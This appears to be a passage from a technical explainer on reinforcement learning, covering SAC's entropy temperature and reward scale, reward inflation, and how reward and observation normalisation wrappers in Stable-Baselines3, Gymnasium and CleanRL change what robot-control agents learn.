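$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[-\log \pi(a_t|s_t)\big] \ge \bar{\mathcal{H}}$$

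The temperature $\alpha$ becomes the multiplier on this constraint, and the algorithm learns it by gradient descent on $\alpha(\mathcal{H}-\bar{\mathcal{H}})$. If the policy is more random than the target, $\alpha$ falls and entropy counts for less in the objective. If it is less random, $\alpha$ rises. The constraint applies to entropy averaged over states, so the policy can act precisely in states that require it and more randomly in others.

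The usual entropy target is −1 per torque, which gives −3 for Hopper because it has three torques. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions. A uniform distribution over an interval of width $w$ has entropy $\ln w$, which is negative when $w$ is less than 1. An entropy of −1 corresponds to a width of 0.37, about 18% of the range from −1 to 1.

The entropy constraint doesn't depend on the reward, so multiplying every reward by $c$ changes neither which policies are allowed nor which of them has the highest return. Only the multiplier, the temperature $\alpha$, changes. It becomes $c$ times as large, so $\alpha/c$ stays the same. In the two-action example, a policy that picks the better action 73% of the time has an entropy of 0.58. If that is the target entropy, making the rewards five times as large raises the temperature from 1 to 5 and leaves the policy unchanged.

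Tuning makes the final objective independent of scale, but the objective still differs from the ordinary one because the agent can choose only among policies with at least the target entropy. The target therefore replaces the reward scale as the setting that controls how random the policy is. In the Minitaur paper, Haarnoja and colleagues found that roughly the same range of targets worked on all four tasks. More recent papers have used targets both above and below the usual one. *FastDSAC* (2026) trains a humanoid with 61 action dimensions on a basketball task. With the usual target of −61, some runs came close to the best policies while others got stuck at returns of about 300. A target of 0 did better, though with only three seeds per setting. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lowered the target to the equivalent of −20 per torque for a humanoid and Walker2d, which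 fall easily when their actions are too random. This target leaves almost no randomness.

Tuning the temperature also takes time. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) reports that the official code starts the temperature at 1, with a suggested learning rate of 0.0003. Implementations usually adjust the logarithm of the temperature, $\alpha$, and Adam changes this logarithm by at most about 0.0003 per update, so a fall from 1 to 0.01 takes at least 15,000 updates. If the rewards are 100 times smaller, the temperature has to fall by another factor of 100, which takes another 15,000 updates. At one update per step, 15,000 updates are a small part of a million-step run, but nearly a tenth of the 160,000 steps in which the real Minitaur learned to walk.

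Until the temperature settles, the ratio $\alpha/c$ depends on the reward scale, and the agent trains on an objective that gives entropy too much or too little weight. The experience it collects in that period stays in the replay buffer. Changes in temperature also change the critic's targets, which include the entropy term. Zhan and colleagues avoid this by training separate critics for reward and entropy, and applying the temperature only when they combine the two. Their algorithm averaged 12,542 on the humanoid, compared with 10,829 for the version it builds on. On Hopper it averaged 3,901 compared with 3,660, but the spread between runs was larger than the gain. Zhan and colleagues also changed the entropy constraint, so the separate critics may not account for all of the improvement.

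Some current configurations limit how low the temperature $\alpha$ can be tuned. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains an underwater robot to follow pipelines, sets a minimum of 0.018. If the rewards are so small that reaching the target entropy requires a lower temperature, $\alpha$ stays at this minimum and the reward scale affects the objective again. Tuning still seems worthwhile in practice, since *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which adapts SAC to legged robots, found that it helped both stability and final performance.

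### Entropy as a payment for each further step

An agent collects the entropy bonus only while the episode continues, so the bonus also affects whether ending the episode is worthwhile. The bonus adds to the reward for each further step when the entropy is positive and subtracts from it when the entropy is negative. Yu and colleagues call this effect reward inflation.

They demonstrate this on a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end, loses 0.05 per step, and can end the episode only by reaching the right end, so going straight there gives the highest return. But choosing actions uniformly at random gives an entropy of 0.69, which is worth about 0.14 per step at a temperature of 0.2. The net gain is 0.09 per step, so the agent does better by staying on the chain. SAC made hardly any progress with the temperature fixed at 0.2. When the temperature was tuned, it eventually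 succeeded every time, but took longer than versions without the inflated values. By the same arithmetic, multiplying the task reward by 3 would raise the penalty to 0.15 per step, and even a fully random agent would lose by staying.

The effect also appears on a simulated two-legged walker, which earns 300 in total for reaching the far end of its course and loses 100 if it falls. Spread over the maximum of 1,600 steps, that 300 is about 0.19 a step. At the starting temperature of 1, the entropy bonus for random torques in the walker's four joints can reach 2.8 a step. Yu and colleagues found that after about a million steps of training, most episodes lasted until the time limit. A copy of the policy saved at two million steps did the splits and stayed there, where it could not fall and could go on collecting entropy. The policy kept this behaviour even though the bonus had shrunk to almost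 nothing by about 1.2 million steps.

Later in training, the entropy term usually becomes negative. A Hopper at its target entropy of −3 receives a penalty of $3\alpha$ per step. At a temperature of 0.2, the penalty is 0.6, more than half the reward of 1 for staying upright. Like any negative constant added to each step's reward, it makes longer episodes less attractive.

### When entropy makes the worse state look better

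The entropy available later can also reverse the ranking of two choices. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example with two decisions, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and any other earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. An agent that maximises return should go to the good state and then choose an action between −0.1 and 0.1.

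At a temperature of 1, the entropy bonus reverses this. A policy that acts uniformly at random within the narrow interval, which is 0.2 wide, has an entropy of $\ln 0.2 = -1.61$, so the good state is worth $1 - 1.61 = -0.61$. In the bad state the agent can act at random, with an entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.69$, so that state is worth $-1 + 0.69 = -0.31$. Discounting by 0.99 gives −0.603 for the good state and −0.304 for the bad one. SAC learned to go to the bad state almost every time, while PPO, with no entropy bonus, learned to go to the good one.

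The exact optimum of SAC's objective is less extreme and, by the formula $e^{Q/\alpha}$, would still choose the good state about 43% of the time. SAC cannot easily divide its choices between the two halves of the allowed range because its policy is a single bell curve squeezed into that range. The reversal also depends on the reward scale. If every reward is multiplied by $c$, the good state is worth $c - 1.61$ and the bad one $-c + 0.69$, so the good state is worth more once $c$ exceeds 1.15.

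Zhang and colleagues make the same connection, remarking that if entropy misleads the agent at a temperature of 1, it also does so at any other temperature $\alpha$ once every reward is multiplied by $\alpha$. They also prove, more generally, that extra states can be added to any task to make the entropy-maximising policy arbitrarily bad while leaving the return-maximising policy unchanged. The theorem shows that such traps can exist, but not that they are common, because the proof relies on rewards in the added states that are set to suit a particular temperature.

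To test whether this happens in practice, they compared SAC and PPO on six control tasks with five seeds each. SAC did worse than PPO on three tasks that require precise control: steering a fast vehicle along a track, flying a quadrotor along a path, and walking with a small four-legged robot. It did better on Hopper, on balancing a two-link arm, and on moving around a wall. SAC learned the quadrotor task well with simplified dynamics that fixed two of the four rotors, but failed when it had to control all four.

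They then trained a second critic on SAC's own experience, leaving entropy out of its targets. In one vehicle state, just before the car left the track, the ordinary critic gave its highest values to actions that took the car further off. The critic without entropy favoured braking and steering back, as PPO did. SAC-AdaEnt modifies SAC so that the policy follows the second critic wherever the two critics disagree strongly. The table gives average returns, with standard deviations.

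| | SAC, temperature 0.2 | SAC, tuned temperature | SAC-AdaEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | −2,004 ± 868 | −1,552 ± 637 | −1,250 ± 725 |
| Quadrotor | −475 ± 245 | −667 ± 233 | −248 ± 45 |
| Hopper | 3,484 ± 324 | 2,572 ± 901 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The quadrotor result is the clearest evidence that entropy in the values was part of the problem, since removing it where the critics disagreed halved the loss and made the runs much more consistent. On the vehicle task the gain is large, but results vary widely between runs. Tuning the temperature helped on the vehicle and hurt on the quadrotor, and it did not bring SAC above PPO on the three precise tasks. A tuned temperature is the same in every state, so it can't reduce the entropy bonus only where precision matters.

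These experiments don't show whether larger rewards would have been enough, because Zhang and colleagues used one fixed temperature and one tuning method, and did not vary the reward scale on the control tasks. SAC and PPO also differ in much more than entropy, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than comparing versions of SAC.

### Exploration and robustness

The same distortion of values can help an agent out of a poor policy. In the task with the wall, PPO's policy moved straight towards the goal, which earned reward at once, and settled in front of the wall. Its exploration then shrank until it no longer tried to go around. SAC's entropy bonus raised the value of actions towards the ends of the wall, and the agent found the way past. Zhang and colleagues describe a state in Hopper where SAC leaned further forward than it would have by following the critic without entropy. This was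 risky at that stage of training but led to faster hopping later.

Entropy can also make training more reliable. In the original paper, Haarnoja and colleagues compared five runs of SAC with five of a deterministic variant that had no entropy bonus, all on the humanoid with 21 torques. The SAC runs were similar, while the deterministic runs varied widely.

An agent that trains with random actions also practises recovering from them. In the Minitaur simulation, the SAC policy withstood sideways pushes of up to 220 newtons for half a second, although its training had included no pushes. The best PPO policy from 1,000 training runs withstood 130 newtons. The real robot, trained only on flat ground, walked over slopes, wooden blocks and steps in all ten repeated tests. Haarnoja and colleagues suspect that entropy is the reason, but they did not test a version of SAC without it.

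Yu and colleagues ran such a test, and their results suggest that most of these benefits do not require entropy in the critic's values. Their variant, SACLite, leaves the entropy bonus out of the critic's targets but keeps it in the policy update, so the agent still acts randomly. Across many control tasks, SACLite matched or exceeded SAC in performance and robustness. Reward scale still affects how random the policy is at a fixed temperature, but later entropy no longer adds to the value of a state. In Zhang and colleagues' two-step example, SACLite's critic would value the good state at about 1 and the bad one at about −1. Even at a temperature of 1, an agent choosing in proportion to $e^{Q/\alpha}$ would then go to the good state 88% of the time.

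## What does a library's running reward normaliser do?

Many users of reinforcement learning libraries let a wrapper estimate a reward scale during training instead of choosing one by hand. The wrapper divides each reward by the spread of the agent's returns so far, which cancels any constant factor in the rewards. But the spread depends on how well the agent is doing, so the scale changes as the agent learns. In some tasks, the wrapper also changes which policy is best by clipping rewards.

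### VecNormalize, line by line

The normalising wrapper in Stable-Baselines3 is called VecNormalize. It handles observations as well as rewards, and a user can switch off either half. As Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize* shows, it does five things with the rewards at every step:

1. It stores a copy of the original rewards.
2. It updates a running discounted return, $R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t$, for each parallel copy of the environment. The default $\gamma$ is 0.99.
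3. It adds the new values of $R$ to a running mean and variance, which all the copies share.
4. It divides each reward by the standard deviation of $R$ and clips the result.
5. It sets $R$ back to zero for every copy whose episode has just ended, whether the robot fell or the time ran out.

The training reward is therefore

$$\tilde r_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r_t}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)+\epsilon}},\ -10,\ 10\right)$$

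where $\epsilon$ is 0.00000001 and prevents division by zero. The wrapper doesn't subtract the mean, which could change the optimal policy. Its documentation describes the limit of 10 as applying to the discounted reward, but the code applies it to the reward of a single step.

The running total $R$ adds up rewards the agent has already received, with less weight on older ones, whereas the return that the agent maximises adds up rewards still to come. If the reward is constant, the two have the same spread, because over an episode they take the same values in opposite order. Gymnasium's developers write in a comment in their version of this code that using the discounted sum rather than the reward "makes no sense" and that they keep it for backward compatibility. That seems too harsh, because the spread of single rewards is a poor guide to the size of the values the critic has to learn.

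The first few normalised rewards are far too large because the normaliser starts with almost no data. If a single environment gives a reward of 1 on the first step, the estimated standard deviation is about 0.014, so the reward becomes 71, which VecNormalize clips to 10. By the tenth step, a reward of 1 becomes 0.37. According to Gymnasium's documentation, the scale will be wrong when the wrapper is new or the policy has recently changed. A user who continues an earlier run should therefore load the saved statistics along with the policy.

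The wrapper's discount factor is separate from the algorithm's, so a user who changes one has to change the other. Suppose PPO trains with a discount of 0.999 on a task that gives a reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps. If the wrapper also uses 0.999, the value at the start of an episode is about 3.5 in normalised units. If the wrapper is left at 0.99, that value is about 32, so the critic has to learn a value roughly nine times as large.

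This description is based on version 2.2.1 of the library. Stable-Baselines3's *Changelog* (2025) records one later change, in release 2.5.0, which converts normalised rewards to 32-bit numbers. Stable-Baselines3's *Changelog* (2026) lists no new features or fixes for the wrapper in release 2.9.0 (June 2026).

### Episode ends in other libraries

Gymnasium's wrapper, NormalizeReward, computes nearly the same ratio but does not clip it. It also updates the running return differently:

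$$R_t = \gamma\,R_{t-1}\,(1-\text{terminated}_t) + r_t$$

When an episode terminates, for example because the robot fell, this formula discards the earlier rewards but keeps the last one, which carries over into the next episode. When a time limit truncates the episode, the whole running return carries over.

The treatment of time limits matters once a robot has stopped falling. Suppose it earns an average of 1 per step, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.5, and every episode runs to the limit of 1,000 steps. In Stable-Baselines3, $R$ climbs from zero towards 100 in each episode. That climb causes most of the spread in $R$, so a reward of 1 becomes 0.05. In Gymnasium, $R$ climbs once and then stays near 100. After a million steps its standard deviation is only about 3.6, so the same reward becomes 0.28. If the reward did not vary, its normalised value would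 be 1.4 at that point and would keep growing as training continued.

Gymnasium has a second version of the wrapper for environments that run in parallel. According to a note in the Gymnasium development documentation, this version restarts the running return when an environment resets. The code does this only if the environment resets within the same step that ends the episode, or if the user resets it explicitly. If the environment resets on the following step, which is the default assumption, the return carries over as in the single-environment version. The step code in the Gymnasium release is the same. Older results may also differ because Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, computed the running return incorrectly from version 0.25 until a correction in version 0.27.

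CleanRL, a collection of single-file algorithm implementations, combines the two designs. Its PPO script for continuous control, *ppo continuous action*, applies Gymnasium's wrapper with PPO's discount factor and then clips the result to between −10 and 10. It wraps each environment separately, so parallel copies keep separate statistics and can scale rewards slightly differently.

RL Baselines3 Zoo, a set of training scripts and tuned settings, turns VecNormalize on or off separately for each environment. Isaac Lab, which simulates many robots at once on a graphics processor, passes its rewards to Stable-Baselines3 unchanged, according to Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab_rl.sb3*, so any normalisation has to come from another wrapper. Isaac Lab also gives that wrapper the same end-of-episode signal for falls and time limits, so VecNormalize would restart its running return after both.

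### How the scale drifts as a robot improves

At a discount of 0.99, a robot that earns 1 per step has a running return of $R = 100(1-0.99^k)$ after $k$ steps. If it always falls after 20 steps, $R$ ranges from 1 to about 18 with a standard deviation of 5.2, so VecNormalize scales each reward to 0.19. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the standard deviation is 19.9 and each reward becomes 0.05.

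In between, the scale overshoots. The table assumes that the robot falls after 20 steps in each episode for the first 100,000 steps of training, then suddenly learns to stay up for 1,000. Gymnasium's running statistics consist of a mean, a variance and a count, and VecNormalize uses the same method, so a value from the first minute of training counts as much as the latest one. The average of $R$ is about 10 in the short episodes and 90 in the long ones, and this gap adds to the variance while the statistics include many values from both.

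| Steps since the robot learned to stay up | Standard deviation of $R$ | A reward of 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 9.7 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 0.041 |
| 100,000 | 43 | 0.023 |
| 900,000 | 31 | 0.033 |
| Long-run limit | 20 | 0.050 |

The normalised reward shrinks by a factor of eight and then recovers slowly. After a million steps, when the run ends, it is still a third below its long-run level, and it would take about ten million steps to come within 7% of that level. Real robots improve more gradually, so their normalised reward would change more smoothly. Its average per step would still fall while the robot was getting better, so it is better to plot the original reward.

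The drift mostly helps the critic. In the task's own units, the value at the start of an episode rises from 18 to 100 when the robot learns to stay up. In normalised units, it is 3.5 before the robot learns this, 2.3 after another 100,000 steps, and 5 in the long run. The critic's targets stay about the same size even though the robot's performance changes greatly, much as they would with PopArt. Unlike PopArt, VecNormalize doesn't adjust the critic's last layer when the scale changes, so the critic has to relearn its values in the new units.

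At any one moment, the wrapper divides every reward by the same number, so apart from clipping, the drift does not change which policy is best for PPO without an entropy bonus. It can change which policy is best for SAC with a fixed temperature. At a temperature of 0.2, scaling the rewards to 0.19 is equivalent to leaving them unscaled and using a temperature of about 1. When the rewards shrink to 0.023, the equivalent temperature rises to about 8.5, which gives the agent a much stronger incentive to act randomly just after it has learned to balance. Automatic tuning would lower the temperature to compensate, but only at the limited speed described in the previous section.

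### When clipping changes the objective

Clipping affects only the rewards largest in magnitude, so it changes their weight relative to the others. For example, a robot might receive −100 when it falls, once every 1,000 steps, while all its other rewards are very small. In VecNormalize, $R$ is close to zero except on the step with the fall, when it is −100. Its variance is about $100^2/1000 = 10$, and its standard deviation is 3.16. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the penalty to −31.6, and clipping then changes it to −10. The small rewards are also divided by 3.16 but are not clipped, so the agent learns as if the penalty on the original scale were −31.6 instead of −100.

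That is enough to change the best policy. Counting only the penalty, a shortcut that gains the robot 5 points is worth taking under the task reward if the risk of a fall is below 5%, but under the training reward that threshold rises to about 16%. A better learning algorithm would not correct this, because the more dangerous policy earns a higher training return.

Gymnasium's wrapper gives a different result because the penalty carries over into the next episode. Its $R$ is −100 at the fall, and the discount then shrinks it to −99, −98 and so on.

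| | Standard deviation of $R$ | Penalty after division | Penalty after clipping | Equivalent penalty in the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VecNormalize | 3.16 | −31.6 | −10 | −31.6 |
| Gymnasium | 20.1 | −5.0 | no clipping | −100 |
| CleanRL | 20.1 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −100 |

The figure of 20.1 happens to match the spread of the true returns. The states leading up to a fall have returns of −100, −99, −98 and so on, counting back from the fall, and the leftover penalty in Gymnasium produces the same numbers in the next episode. VecNormalize doesn't produce them because its running total includes only past rewards and resets after the fall. CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 therefore train agents on different objectives in this task, even though they have the same clipping range and default discount.

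VecNormalize distorts the reward more as falls become rarer. If nearly all the variance comes from a penalty that occurs once every $n$ steps, the normalised penalty is about $-\sqrt{n}$, whatever its original size. Clipping begins once the robot falls less than once every 100 steps. At one fall per 10,000 steps, the penalty is −100 after division, and clipping reduces it to −10 before the agent trains on it. Frequent falls early in training remain in the running statistics, which delays this effect but does not prevent it.

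Rare bonuses hit the same limit. Suppose a task gives a reward of 100 for one outcome and 200 for a better one, each about once every 2,000 steps. If the rewards come at the end of episodes, the standard deviation of $R$ is about 5. Dividing by it gives 20 and 40, and the wrapper clips both to 10. The agent then has no reason to prefer the better outcome.

Clipping rarely matters when the reward is steady. If the robot also earns 1 per step, the standard deviation of $R$ is about 20 and the penalty of 100 becomes −5, well inside the limit. Hopper and most other standard walking tasks have steady rewards like this, so benchmark results on them are weak evidence of what clipping does when reward is sparse.

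### How much normalisation helps

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, examined nine features of OpenAI's PPO code that the original PPO paper described only briefly or not at all. They tested four of these in all 16 combinations: reward scaling, value clipping, a special scheme for setting the networks' initial weights, and a learning rate that falls during training. For each combination, they trained a simulated humanoid and the two-legged Walker2d at a range of learning rates, with five random seeds, and kept the best learning rate. Reward scaling, the initialisation scheme and the falling learning rate each had a significant effect, and the highest scores required all three.

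The 16 combinations did not vary reward clipping or observation normalisation, because testing every combination of all nine features would have needed too much computing. The results are histograms, split by whether a feature was on or off. They show that the best agents had reward scaling but do not give its average effect.

A second experiment compared PPO with its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation). TRPO explicitly constrains how far each update may move the policy's action probabilities, whereas PPO clips the probability ratio. PPO had performed better than TRPO, and many researchers credited the clipping. Engstrom and colleagues removed the extra features from PPO and added them to TRPO, then trained at least 80 agents for each entry below. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

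| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra features | 3,292 [3,157–3,426] | 2,513 [2,391–2,632] | 806 [785–827] |
| PPO without them | 2,735 [2,602–2,866] | 2,142 [2,008–2,279] | 674 [656–695] |
| TRPO with them | 3,050 [2,976–3,126] | 2,466 [2,381–2,549] | 1,030 [979–1,083] |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 [2,709–2,873] | 2,043 [1,948–2,136] | 586 [576–596] |

On Hopper, the extra features improved PPO by 17% and TRPO by 21%, and the two algorithms scored about the same when both had them. On the humanoid, TRPO with the features did better than PPO. Most of PPO's advantage over TRPO therefore came from these features, which include reward scaling. The experiment added or removed them together, so it is unclear how much reward scaling contributed.

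Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO without its limit on the probability ratio and searched for the best combination of the other features. The best combinations for Walker2d and Hopper divided by the spread of the rewards instead of the returns, with clipping ranges of ±30 and ±2.5 respectively. The best combination for the humanoid divided by the spread of the returns, as usual, with a range of ±10. The standard method is apparently not the only one that works, although the search varied other settings at the same time.

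### Constant scaling and the critic

If reward scaling helps because it makes the rewards a convenient size, a fixed number should work as well as a running estimate. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested this with PPO on MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs per setting. Scaling more than doubled the average reward on the humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper, and a constant factor matched the running normaliser, so the drift in scale was not needed for good performance on these tasks. A constant also keeps the reward's units fixed, and unless the rewards are also clipped, it cannot change the objective of an algorithm like PPO. However, someone has to choose the constant, and one that works well for one task may work poorly for another.

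Hsu and colleagues suggest that scaling matters because it brings the rewards closer to the size of an untrained critic's estimates. They plotted the normalised advantages from the first 100 steps of training. Without scaling, the distributions were uneven, as they would be if the rewards were much larger than the critic's estimates. Scaling made them smoother, especially on the three tasks where it improved performance most. This fits their explanation, but they did not test whether a better starting point for the critic would make scaling unnecessary.

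Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) provide more direct evidence about the critic in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*. They used the simplest algorithm of this family, which has no limit on the probability ratio and normally updates the policy and the critic once each per batch of data. They varied the number of critic updates without changing the policy update. With 50 or more critic updates per batch, the algorithm matched PPO on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, and beat it on Ant and the humanoid. The critic's estimates also moved closer to the returns the robot actually received.

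They then switched reward normalisation on and off. It improved the simple algorithm with one or ten critic updates per batch, but made no significant difference with 100. This is consistent with normalisation mainly helping a critic that has too few updates to reach large values.

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why critics fall behind. In a chaotic system, where small differences grow quickly, a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the policy's weights can change the return by an amount on the order of

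$$|\Delta\theta|^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how fast nearby trajectories separate. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $\lambda$ at 0.02, $\alpha$ is about 0.5, so a change of 0.0001 in the weights could change the return on the order of 0.01. The critic's output changes only in proportion to its own weights, so it needs more or larger updates to keep up. This is an estimate of how fast returns can change, and it does not establish that they change that fast throughout training.

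Hsu and colleagues found a large benefit from scaling with PPO, while Wang and colleagues describe its effect as negligible. The critic's learning rate may explain the difference. Both gave the critic a little over 300 updates per batch, but Hsu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for it and Wang and colleagues used 0.0003.

At the lower learning rate, Adam can raise the critic's output by at most about 0.0013 per update, according to the earlier estimate. Reaching Hopper's value of about 300 would take about 230,000 updates at that pace, but a million-step run has only about 156,000. Normalisation reduces the value to about 5, which takes fewer than 4,000 updates. At the higher learning rate, the critic reaches even the unscaled value early in the five million steps that Wang and colleagues used to train on Hopper.

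Engstrom and colleagues tuned the critic's learning rate and still needed reward scaling to get the highest scores, so slow critic learning may not explain all of their findings. They may have tried too narrow a range of learning rates, or the reward scale may also matter through other parts of their code, such as value clipping.

### Giving old data less weight

Averaging over the whole of training works well when the reward's distribution stays the same, which it seldom does in reinforcement learning. The problem is greater when the reward is learned. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) train one policy to perform many distinguishable skills and use its success to estimate how much control an agent has from each state. A second policy receives that estimate as its reward. The estimate can rise as the first policy learns, so a running normaliser would divide late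 rewards by a spread calculated partly from rewards given when the first policy was much less capable.

Xia and Li (2025), in *K-Score*, propose replacing the running average with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that moves while noisy measurements of it come in. They treat each return $G$ as a noisy measurement of a drifting mean $x$. The filter also keeps a variance $P$, which expresses how uncertain it is about $x$. For each new return it computes

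$$K = \frac{P+Q}{P+Q+R_n},\qquad x \leftarrow x + K(G-x),\qquad P \leftarrow (1-K)(P+Q)$$

and passes on $(G-x)/\sqrt{P+\epsilon}$. Here $Q$ is how much the mean may drift between measurements, and $R_n$ is the variance of the noise. With $Q$ at 0.01 and $R_n$ at 1, $K$ settles at about 0.095, so each new return moves the estimate by nearly a tenth of the difference. Old returns soon lose their influence, whereas in a plain average they keep it for the rest of training.

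PPO with the filter reached a target score on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, after 77 episodes, compared with 306 for ordinary standardisation, which subtracts a running mean and divides by a running standard deviation. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, it needed 750 episodes instead of 991. These results are weak grounds for preferring the filter on robots, because both tasks have only a few discrete actions, Xia and Li tuned the noise settings for each task, and they did not compare the filter with VecNormalize, which scales rewards and leaves the mean in place. Their CartPole results also showed no steady trend as $Q$ increased, with 69 episodes needed at 0.01, 170 at 0.1 and 98 at 1.

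The filter also does not correct for reward scale as a normaliser does. $P$ measures uncertainty about the mean, not the spread of the returns, and with fixed noise settings it does not depend on the data. In the example above, $P$ settles at about 0.095 whatever the rewards are, so the filter multiplies the difference from the mean by about 3.2. If every reward is 100 times as large, the output eventually becomes 100 times as large too.

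A second version of the filter estimates $R_n$ from recent errors, which only partly corrects for reward scale. Multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies $R_n$ by $c^2$, and when $Q$ is small, $P$ is roughly $\sqrt{Q R_n}$. The divisor $\sqrt{P}$ then grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{c}$, so rewards 100 times as large still produce outputs about ten times as large. Any faster learning in these experiments may therefore have come from a more up-to-date mean rather than better scaling.

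## How does normalising observations affect behaviour?

VecNormalize also rescales the observations, the numbers the policy uses to choose its actions. This doesn't change the reward. It does affect how quickly the policy learns to use each input and how the trained robot reacts to states that were rare in training, even though in principle it only changes the units of the inputs.

For each input $o$, such as one joint angle, the wrapper keeps a running mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over all observations so far. The policy and the critic then receive

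$$\tilde o = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{o-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},\ -c,\ c\right)$$

In Stable-Baselines3, $c$ is 10 and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$ by default. A normalised value of 2 means the input is two standard deviations above its average so far.

With fixed statistics and no clipping, this changes nothing about the task. The first layer of a network multiplies each input by a weight $w$ and adds a bias $b$. Ignoring the tiny $\epsilon$,

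$$w\,o + b = (w\sigma)\,\tilde o + (b + w\mu)$$

so a network with normalised inputs can reproduce any network with raw inputs by using different weights. The two robots would move identically and earn the same return, and the optimal policy is therefore the same.

Clipping breaks this equivalence because it discards information. Normalising with statistics from only recent observations does too. If the mean covered only the last few seconds, Hoppers moving at a steady 1 and 2 metres per second would both have a normalised speed near zero, and the policy could not respond differently to the two speeds. VecNormalize largely avoids this because its statistics cover all of training.

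### An angle and a velocity

Suppose a policy has two inputs, a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a velocity with a standard deviation of 10, both with a mean of zero. In an untrained network, their random weights are about the same size, say 0.2. The table shows how much a typical deviation in each input adds to a unit in the first hidden layer, and how much one Adam step at a learning rate of 0.0003 can change that amount.

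| | Raw angle | Raw velocity | Either input, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical deviation | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Contribution to the hidden unit | 0.02 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Largest change per Adam step | 0.00003 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |

Before normalisation, the velocity accounts for 99.99% of the variance in the hidden unit's input. It also pushes a tanh unit's output to about 0.96, where the curve is nearly flat, so a typical change in the angle changes the output by only about 0.0014. After normalisation, the same change in the angle changes the output by nearly 0.2.

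The untrained robot therefore responds almost entirely to velocity. If it needs the angle to balance, training must first make it respond more to the angle. This is slow because the angle's contribution changes only a hundredth as fast as the velocity's. With plain gradient descent the ratio would be one to 10,000, since each weight's gradient is also proportional to its input. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) gives two reasons for normalising: it balances learning speeds, and weights can change sign more easily when inputs have a mean near zero.

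### Small disturbances that become large signals

Normalisation gives every input the same spread, including inputs that hardly varied in training. Suppose a sensor reading had a standard deviation of 0.001 in simulation and is off by 0.01 on the real robot. The policy receives a 10, the largest value the default clip range allows. With a weight of 0.2, this adds 2 to a hidden unit, whereas the raw error would have added 0.002.

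The agent may also respond arbitrarily when an input that stayed constant during training first changes. The normalised value of such an input is zero throughout training. Since a weight's gradient is proportional to its input, the weight on this input stays at its random starting value, and the first disturbance affects the motors through that random weight.

Setting a minimum for the divisor limits how much normalisation magnifies errors. For a constant input, Stable-Baselines3's $\epsilon$ acts as a minimum of 0.0001, so an error of 0.002 becomes 20 before clipping. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), which compares ways of training agents from demonstrations, uses a minimum of 0.001, so the same error becomes 2.

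The problem can also appear during training. If an input stays constant for $n$ steps and then jumps, the updated standard deviation is about the size of the jump divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The normalised jump is therefore about $\sqrt{n}$, or 100 after 10,000 constant steps, regardless of its original size, provided the original jump is large enough for $\epsilon$ not to matter.

In *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018), one team in a competition to make a simulated musculoskeletal model run reports trouble with the automatic observation filter in OpenAI's PPO code. Some inputs had a standard deviation close to zero at first, which later produced huge values that saturated the network. The team switched the filter off and scaled every input by hand, checking the means and standard deviations after each run.

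### Extreme states that look alike

Suppose a robot's torso rotates with a standard deviation of 0.5 radians per second in training. A moderate push makes it rotate at 6 radians per second and a hard push at 12. These are 12 and 24 standard deviations from the mean, so the normalisation wrapper clips both normalised values to 10. Unless other inputs distinguish the two pushes, the policy has to respond to both with the same torques, even if only the harder one requires a quick step.

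Clipping normalised observations does not change how the reward ranks behaviours, but it prevents the robot from carrying out some of them. If the best response to a push depends on a difference that clipping removes, the best policy available to the robot earns less than it would without clipping. Clipping at 10 standard deviations from the mean rarely matters in ordinary training, but clipping at one would affect about a third of the values of a normally distributed input.

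### Statistics as part of the policy

A trained controller consists of the network and the normalisation statistics. If a user loads the network from the earlier example without the statistics, it receives an angle of 0.2 as 0.2 instead of 2, and a velocity of 20 as 20 instead of 2. The robot then underreacts to the angle and overreacts to the velocity, even though the network's weights have not changed since training.

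This mistake is easy to make because Stable-Baselines3 saves the wrapper separately from the policy. Creating a new wrapper does not help, because it updates its mean before it normalises. With a single environment, the first observation becomes the mean, so every input to the policy is nearly zero. The policy then acts as if the robot were in its average training state, whatever its actual position.

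The wrapper also keeps updating its statistics after training unless the user turns its training flag off. Suppose a robot trained for a million steps with an average lean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, and now carries a load that makes it lean by 0.2 on average. At first the policy receives that lean as a normalised value of 2. After another million steps, the mean has risen to 0.1 and the standard deviation to 0.14, so the policy receives 0.7 and corrects the same lean less, even though its network hasn't changed.

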